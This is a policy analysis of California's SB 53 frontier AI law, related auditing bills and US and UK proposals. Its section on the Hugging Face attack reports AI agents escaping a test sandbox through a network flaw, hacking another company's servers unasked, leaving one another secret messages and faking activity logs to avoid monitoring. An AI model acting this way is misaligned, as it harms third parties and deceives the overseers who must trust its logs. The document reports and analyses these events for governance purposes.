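Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes Newsom's objection that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

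Newsom also asked a group of experts for advice. In June 2025, the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which bases its principles on "trust but verify". The next month, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, expanded SB 53 to draw on the group's recommendations, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so quickly that an early law may entrench ineffective rules, but waiting could leave the public exposed. Developers hold much of the technical expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own risk management and requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and the evidence helps legislators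 write better laws later.

Several people who worked on the Carnegie report have since taken jobs connected with SB 53. One of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also helped lead Newsom's expert group and now works at Anthropic. Another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law. The report is therefore well informed but not detached. Its reasoning is still a fair way to judge the law, because by that reasoning a modest law can succeed if it produces useful evidence that somebody can check.

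### Who has to comply

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies.

| Duty | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
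| Publish a report with each new model | Basic facts, such as intended uses | Also summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements | About catastrophic risk and its management | Also about following its framework |
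| Protect whistleblowers who work on these risks | Yes | Also provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty under SB 53 | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a company that had raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing could train one of the world's most capable models without having to write a framework. It is also odd that SB 53 sets no fine for a smaller developer that hides an incident, as the last row shows.

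For a large developer, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum fine for a large company is 3%. California's penalty depends on the severity of the violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

The framework only has to cover catastrophic risk, for which the statute sets a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as a loss of property. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

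Another exclusion covers information that the public can already get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". This wording fixes the baseline for marginal risk, which few of the companies had done themselves. Some developers use their competitors' models as the baseline, but under SB 53 a developer cannot dismiss dangerous instructions from its model on the ground that a competitor's model would have provided them too.

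### Ten subjects and no minimum

According to the text in AGORA, a large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

1. Using national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices.
2. Setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them.
3. Adding safeguards in response to the test results.
4. Reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.
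5. Having third parties assess the risks and the safeguards.
6. Revising the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new public report.
7. Protecting the weights of unreleased models.
8. Detecting critical safety incidents and responding to them.
9. Organizing the company so that it carries out all of this.
10. Managing the risks of using its own models internally, including a model that gets around oversight.

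This list is sensible because it covers most of the risk-management cycle and includes internal use, about which companies had disclosed little. But the company only has to describe its approach to each subject. For the fifth, it could write that it will consider hiring outside assessors when it thinks they would be useful. By contrast, the EU's code of practice normally requires signatories to give independent evaluators access to their models.

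SB 53 makes a framework binding by requiring the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish it. If a company promises to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons and then skips a test, it has broken state law. The Attorney General cannot enforce a statement that the company "may" test. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve company frameworks before the law took effect, the median score was 18%, and SB 53 does not require any company to score higher.

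A developer can also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the unredacted version for five years. Investigators can then ask for that version later, but the public has to trust that the redactions are justified.

### What the clause on standards requires

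The first subject on the list is the framework's main link to outside guidance. A developer that left it out would have an incomplete framework and could face a penalty. A developer that addresses it must then follow what it has published.

SB 53 makes a standard binding on a developer only as far as the developer chooses. If a company writes that it follows ISO/IEC 42001, the voluntary international standard on managing AI, for all its frontier models, it could pay a civil penalty for ignoring that standard. A company could instead write that it reviews relevant standards and adopts them where appropriate. That also describes its approach, but proving that the company broke such a promise would be very hard, so a cautious lawyer would recommend this wording.

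The statute does not name the standards or define "industry-consensus best practices". NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is an obvious candidate for a national standard, though strictly speaking it is guidance. The Frontier Model Forum's reports plausibly represent industry consensus, because most of the leading developers belong to the forum. The Berkeley profile is harder to classify because university researchers wrote it and no standards body has adopted it. A developer could probably leave it out of its framework without breaking the law.

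Offshore operators must "meet or exceed" the oil industry's guide to safety management, but they only had to describe how they evaluated its guide to cementing wells. California chose the second, weaker kind of duty, probably with good reason. The existing ISO standards on AI risk mainly concern narrow systems, so requiring developers to meet them might have produced a lot of paperwork about the wrong risks.

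One advantage of the clause over incorporation by reference is that a developer can promise to follow the current edition of a standard, so the law doesn't have to be amended when a standards body revises its text. Offshore operators, by contrast, are still subject to a rule that cites a 2004 edition. The drawback is that no public body decides when a developer's practices have become outdated. The developer must review its framework at least once a year, but has to update it only "as appropriate".

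The clause could become more demanding without any change to its wording. Few detailed standards for frontier models exist today, but if a standards body published one and most developers adopted it, a company that ignored it would have to explain why in a public document.

### Promising little, then promising less

Critics thought the legislature had given up too much. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues more generally that "mere transparency is insufficient". A developer can start with an undemanding framework and replace it with a weaker one if compliance becomes inconvenient.

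SB 53 allows a company to change its framework without anyone's approval. Within 30 days of a material change, the company must publish the new version and a justification, but the law doesn't define what makes a justification adequate. Suppose a framework forbids the release of a model above a certain cyber threshold. The company raises the threshold on March 1, releases a model that exceeds the old threshold on March 2, and publishes the new framework on March 30. For those four weeks, the public sees only the old threshold. SB 53 doesn't specify which version the company had to follow on March 2, so a court might have to decide.

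Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause shows how little SB 53 would prevent. The new version of its policy took effect less than two months after the law did. Even if that policy counted as Anthropic's framework under the law, the company only had to publish the change and explain it, which it did.

SB 53 makes it harder for a developer to weaken a promise quietly. In 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework without a clear justification. A large developer that did so now would have to publish a justification if the change was material, and could not make misleading statements about its risk management. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025)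 similarly present SB 53 as a model for laws that generate evidence in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*.

This is a reasonable defense of SB 53 as a first step. Legislators who can compare several years of published frameworks will know more about what to require, and a company that has repeatedly kept a promise will struggle to argue that it is impossible to keep. But making this defense means accepting the objection's main point, that the law does not limit how much risk a developer may take. The defense also depends on evidence reaching the state, and the part of the law meant to ensure that failed its first serious test in July 2026.

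### What developers must report

A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The statute recognizes four kinds of incident:

1. Somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
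2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behavior.

The reports are exempt from California's public-records law. Members of the public can also report incidents, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal for developers and the public. From January 2027, Cal OES must publish a yearly summary without identifying details.

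A developer can follow a federal guidance document instead of these reporting rules, but only after the office has adopted a regulation designating that document. The document must aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, and it must contain reporting standards about as strict as California's. A general guide such as NIST's framework would not qualify without such standards.

The alternative replaces the duty to report incidents but not the duty to publish a framework. The federal document doesn't have to require a report to California, so a developer could comply by reporting only to a federal agency. The state would then lose some of the evidence that SB 53 is supposed to produce.

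### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. The models found an unknown flaw in the only service connecting their test environment to the internet, got online, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

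Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The first three categories did not apply because nobody was known to have been hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The EU's code would probably have required a report within five days, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

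The fourth category is less clear. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute excludes only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks a lot like deceiving a developer to avoid monitoring. Whether it showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk" is debatable, but about 700 agents had joined an attack on another company's servers without being asked.

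Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings. In September, the office still took a narrow view. A spokesperson said the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable. That describes the statute fairly, but it also means that the public learned the details because OpenAI disclosed them and let outside investigators in. OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities weeks earlier. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

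Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". This uncertainty is a worse problem for a law that relies on verification than one unreported attack. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Newsom's office answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

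The law's update process will not fix the gap. The Department of Technology reviews the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer each year, but it isn't required to review the definition of a critical safety incident. The department can also only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to pass an amendment to make them.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say the main choices in putting SB 53 into practice include which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. They also say that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Getting that information seems the most urgent task after the attack on Hugging Face, because officials cannot sort through reports that no one is required to send.

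### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta, who alone can sue for penalties under SB 53, began building an "accountability program" for AI in early 2026, according to *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (Reuters, 2026). In August, he opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. At the end of September, he served a subpoena as part of that investigation, as described in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

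On November 16, California Attorney General Bonta announced a lawsuit against OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it kept such tests under strict control and constant oversight.

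Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the state says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court.

The first page of the complaint cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter in the case, because an unfair-competition claim can rest on breaches of other statutes. But the older laws have advantages for the state. They don't depend on the definition of a critical safety incident, and Bonta is asking for a court order as well as money, while the penalty section of SB 53 provides only for fines. An order that made OpenAI change how it tests models could affect the company far more than a $1 million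 fine.

SB 53 allows such cases by stating that its duties add to those under other laws. The case also gives companies a reason to be careful about what they publish, because a statement that tests take place under constant oversight can become evidence against them, whether or not it appears in a legally required framework.

### Two documents from one company

Mission Local reports that OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but called for a stronger SB 53 after the attack. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines two OpenAI governance documents: the Preparedness Framework, which sets the High and Critical thresholds, and a separate Frontier Governance Framework.

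A company may have good reasons to keep its legal commitments and its broader policy in separate documents. Engineers need to revise technical thresholds often, and lawyers want a stable document that clearly covers all ten subjects. But the company could put its modest promises in the legal document and its ambitious ones in the policy, then argue that the state can enforce only the legal document.

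SB 53 may not allow such a clear separation between the two documents. It defines a framework broadly, as a developer's documented protocols for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, so a court could decide that both qualify. The ban on false statements also applies to what a company says about managing catastrophic risk in any document, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. But a promise that was honest when the company made it does not become false because the company later changes its mind. The duty to follow the framework protects the public in that situation, so it matters which document counts as the framework.

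New York and Illinois have since enacted laws with the same main elements as California's: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international approaches up to June 2026, found that states still disagreed on key definitions and on whom their laws should cover. A developer could therefore be required to follow its safety framework in one state but not in another.

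### Independent auditors, from 2028

Outsiders can learn only so much from what a company publishes, even when the company is completely honest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that many details of a developer's safeguards are confidential, often for good reason, and take expertise to interpret. It proposes that, as in financial markets, independent auditors see the private information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

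California Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, on September 9, 2026. An earlier draft of SB 813 would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. The commission was still in the bill on July 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), but the legislature removed it before passing the bill.

The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a smaller role to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency. By January 1, 2028, the agency must set out how an auditor can become an "independent verification organization", a title for those with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. It must also decide when to suspend or remove the title, for example after a conflict of interest or a serious misstatement in an audit report.

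An independent verification organization can take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and the company cannot control the organization's conclusions. These rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest. Like offshore auditors, however, the organization still has an incentive to please a client that might hire it again next year. It must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence.

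The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. This may be the most useful part of the law for SB 53, because the groups could specify good practice in more detail than the ten subjects do. The agency then reports the groups' findings to the legislature. Without the commission, however, California has no specialist body responsible for turning those findings into official safety standards.

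AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody can sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit without registering. SB 813 uses the same term for an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

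The legislature softened this bill too. A draft would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The official summary of the final version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor who hopes to be hired after the audit has much the same reason to be lenient as one who seeks a job during it.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
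|---|---|---|
| Main date | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |
| What the state does | Designates expert organizations | Registers auditors |
| Compulsory for auditors? | No, the title is optional | Yes, for covered audits |
| Compulsory for developers? | No | The bill regulates auditors, not developers |

SB 813 explicitly does not require developers to hire an independent verification organization or undergo an audit to operate in California. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary. A developer with something to hide can decline an audit, and neither of the two laws gives auditors a right to demand documents the developer wants to keep private. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack had the same weakness, since OpenAI set the investigation's limits.

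Software companies may object to the cost of audits, especially if several governments and customers each want their own. SB 813 partly addresses this by directing the agency to accept equivalent audits where practicable. A harder problem is that the state will certify experts in a field with few settled methods. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but may have no reliable way to tell whether passing them makes a model safe. The final text appropriately reflects this uncertainty. The state must publish a notice that it does not endorse any AI system, and in a lawsuit over harm, an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

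That last provision gives developers their strongest reason to volunteer. Unlike a developer that had refused every audit, a company that had passed a serious one could use it as evidence of due care, although a court could still find that the company had been careless.

On December 7, 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 to go further than SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, welcomed it as bringing SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that it was one of several frontier AI bills that day, some of them on independent oversight of developers. Congress could still override much of this, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

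## Washington, London and Beijing in 2026: voluntary guidance and proposals for binding rules

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by early December 2026, so California's rules remained in force. President Trump's administration relied on voluntary agreements with developers. The British and Chinese governments also dealt with the most severe risks mainly through guidance, although China has an established legal process for turning guidance into mandatory standards. Members of Congress have proposed several binding alternatives, which differ most clearly in who would write the safety standards.

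### The executive order of June 2

An executive order directs federal agencies, but it cannot create new duties for private companies unless a statute already gives the president that power. Trump's earlier orders on AI mostly removed or resisted rules. He revoked the Biden administration's AI order in January 2025 and directed agencies to challenge state AI regulations that December, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

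Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, partly changed the direction of US policy in response to what advanced models could do to computer networks. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War (formerly Defense) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The process must include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which collects electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify.

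They also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with the government. A power company or hospital group with early access could find and fix weaknesses in its own systems before attackers had the same model.

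The order leaves the most important threshold to an intelligence agency working in secret. Secrecy helps because a published test would tell attackers which weaknesses worried the government, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. But outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible, and a developer learns the results only where the agencies think it appropriate. NIST, which would normally have a large part in writing such tests, is only one of the bodies that the three departments consult. The threshold also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was bad at hacking would fall outside it.

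Agencies may not use the order's section on frontier models to require licensing or approval before release. Trump had canceled a signing event in May because of the wording of an earlier draft. PBS reported that he told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said nothing should get in the way of that lead.

Ropes & Gray nevertheless describes the framework as voluntary with mandatory implications. That seems right in one respect, because once agencies have staff, tests and a routine for reviewing models, Congress could make those reviews compulsory much faster than it could set up a new review system.

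### A testing framework the public has not seen

The framework was due by August 1, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). In a September 9 letter to Trump, 28 organizations asked the administration to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They included the free-market group Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress.

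The organizations accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for national security, but they wanted to see the standards, the structure and how the process worked. They worried most that the government would see the most powerful models before anyone else and might be able to restrict the public's access to them, and that nobody outside could check how it used that position. They also warned that sharing a framework only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and lead to "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees.

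The complaint about smaller developers is strong, because a company cannot prepare for a review whose terms it has never read. An unpublished framework also could not gain legal force through incorporation by reference, which requires a document to be reasonably available. The administration could probably meet most of the request by keeping the test questions classified and publishing the procedure, including who decides, how long a review takes and whether a developer can dispute the result.

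### The accord of September 29

During the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents in which their models had reached beyond test environments. On September 29, Trump and six company leaders signed a two-page document, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence" on the same day.)

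The signers were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon were not among them, though both have safety frameworks and have signed the EU's code.

The accord has four points:

1. Internal controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
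2. An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board should oversee all this, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

This is close to how the EU's code suggests dividing responsibility inside a company. The promise of an outside auditor goes further than many companies' own frameworks did. Some of the other steps were less of a concession, since the companies were already taking them in some form or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

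The weakness is that the second and third points cover only whether the controls work as intended, and each company decides what its controls are intended to do. Suppose a company designs a filter to block nine out of ten requests for help with a cyberattack. If the filter does so, an auditor can truthfully report that it works. Judging whether the tenth request poses an unacceptable risk is outside the auditor's task. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so for now the industry writes the standards.

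### Deadlines without a penalty

The commitments had no dates until the White House published some on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each of the six companies is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

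The order of these dates is a little strange, since the auditors could arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to check are in place. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing. And because the standards are internal to each company, auditors could check six companies against six different sets of requirements and reach the same favorable conclusion about each.

The White House announced no mechanism for enforcing the AI developers' safety commitments (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). House Speaker Mike Johnson described the commitments as voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other, because "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

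American nuclear utilities reasoned in much the same way after Three Mile Island. They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to send inspectors into one another's plants, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant if that failed. The AI companies, by contrast, have promised to hold meetings and hire their own auditors. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force, the government body that oversees the accord, has no statutory authority. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the task force began work in October, it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Without statutory authority, the task force cannot itself penalize a developer that doesn't report.

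Other laws might still give the promises some force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that mislead consumers, and California's attorney general is already using state law to sue OpenAI over its public assurances about testing. A signatory that advertised outside audits but never commissioned one would be taking a legal risk. Federal enforcement is uncertain, though. Duball noted that Trump did not include the FTC when he listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI.

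The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Zuckerberg likewise called the accord a start. If the four points became law as written, each company would have to have an auditor but could still decide what the auditor checks.

### From a June draft to the FRONTIER Act

At about the time of the executive order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were working on a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have created a federal framework for AI and temporarily overridden some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The override would appeal to companies that face different rules in each state. It would also make the strength of the federal rules matter much more, because the overridden state laws could not make up for weak federal ones.

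On July 23, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that increased with the developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and model cards. The bill's sponsors wanted uniform national standards for these activities so that companies would not face differing state rules.

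The bill resembled California's law with compulsory audits added. Congress would have decided which documents and checks a developer needed, but much of the content would have come from the developers' own frameworks. An audit makes it harder for a developer to ignore its framework but does not by itself make the framework more demanding.

Agreement then became harder to reach. In September, opponents blocked a bill for mandatory reviews. Johnson said that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House report on AI and that consensus was "elusive". By December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte was not formally a sponsor of the new version.

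### Three bills and one plan

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare Trahan's revised bill with two proposals from the first week of December. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with support from both parties. All three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift.

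| | Who sets the safety standard | Who tests the model | How the government can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The companies | Company teams and auditors they hire | No power to do so |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standard | Independent verification organizations | Block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval decides what may be released | Independent verification organizations | Refuse approval |
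| SAFE AI Act | The government | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block release; emergency orders to halt |

The revised FRONTIER Act would let the regulator stop a dangerous model, but there would be no binding standard for how safe a model had to be. The regulator would have to decide case by case, as the European Commission would if it rejected a developer's criteria for acceptable risk. This would suit a field where nobody yet knows how to write a good general standard. But developers could not easily predict the decisions, and a cautious regulator might hesitate to block an important product without a rule to point to, especially if the company threatened to sue.

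Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, much as a nuclear plant needs a license to operate. The June order expressly does not authorize such a requirement. Hashim and colleagues nevertheless think the act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach, which suggests that the voluntary reviews already influence releases more than the order's wording implies. If the system were written into law, developers would at least know what they were applying for and who could refuse.

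The bill follows from an argument Schiff made in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). Some of the largest companies had suggested placing independent monitors inside AI developers, and Schiff wanted a law that applied the idea to every company, not just those that volunteer.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would write the standards, test models before companies used them internally or released them, and block releases that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. If a model broke into another firm's servers during a test, its developer could therefore owe compensation even if the developer had followed its own procedures.

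The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, require companies to keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. However, the wording they quote has companies "specify" the limits, so developers might still propose the numbers. Much would then depend on whether CAISI had the expertise and willingness to reject limits that were too loose.

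Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The technology could change a lot in that time, but 18 months may not be too long for setting up a regulator. FERC needed about as long to approve its first mandatory grid standards, even though it could start from NERC's existing rules. The emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately, so it is probably the most important part of the draft for the first two years.

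Amodei's November 2026 plan is close to the SAFE AI Act in several respects. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause. The power to block training matters because a dangerous model can escape or be stolen before anyone tries to release it, and the June order and the accord's deadlines deal mostly with review and organization. Amodei runs one of the companies that would have to comply, which gives his proposal some credibility but also gives him a stake in the outcome.

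None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump opposed federal AI legislation as recently as September, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

### Should the government write the standards?

On September 16, 20 organizations and five individuals asked the Senate to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding, enforceable safety standards. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), they also asked for compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The signers included Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

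Their central argument is that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow. The summer's incidents support this well, since officials and the public learned about the attack on Hugging Face largely from what the companies chose to disclose. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was also doubtful about putting "so much faith in self-policing" and warned that the consequences of such incidents would grow as models improved.

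The letter is less persuasive on whether the government could write good standards soon. Much of the existing guidance, including the Berkeley profile, is too vague to enforce. The government would need to hire people who could write something better, in competition with companies that pay far more.

Opponents of binding rules say this is the reason to wait. The House report that Johnson called obsolete illustrates how quickly detailed advice on AI can age. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the same university as Jia, saw the accord as balancing regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord a positive step in many ways but acknowledged that it left questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

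The argument from speed works better against a statute that fixes technical details, such as a particular test score, than against one that defines the harm to prevent and lets a regulator revise the details. While Congress waits, companies set the standards and courts decide afterward who pays. According to Duball, Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it was unclear which laws would apply. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research center, wanted both regulation and strong liability, so that developers would bear more of the costs they now impose on others.

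Another objection is that binding rules would protect established companies, which can afford lawyers, auditors and a delayed release when a new competitor may not. Schiff was glad that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation", but a skeptic would find that suspicious. The objection applies most strongly to licensing, because an established company could benefit from every month that a rival waited for approval.

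Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting smaller developers, as the original FRONTIER Act did in part by varying its requirements with size. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said it focused on "the handful of companies" with the most advanced models. Exemptions also carry a risk, since a small company can train a dangerous model. Voluntary arrangements can favor incumbents just as much. The six companies that signed the accord will meet to write standards for an industry that includes their competitors, and the government's testing framework may be familiar only to the companies that helped design it.

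### Britain waits for international principles

Britain's AISI is one of the most capable government testing teams, but no law makes developers submit their models to it, so it tests them by agreement with the companies. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the idea in its first legislative program but has still not introduced a bill.

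In November 2026, a House of Commons committee drew attention to two gaps in the British approach: undefined harms and missing powers. The gaps are connected because Parliament can hardly give an official the power to delay a model without saying what danger would justify the delay, and defining the danger achieves little if no official can act on it.

When AISI tested two OpenAI models in December, its researchers could publish their findings and discuss them with OpenAI, but they could not order the company to add safeguards, postpone a release or repeat the tests on a later version. In the EU, the Commission can at least demand access to a model and, in urgent cases, keep it off the market.

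Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles on AI should come before a dedicated British law. His office said on November 30 that he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on keeping humans in control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

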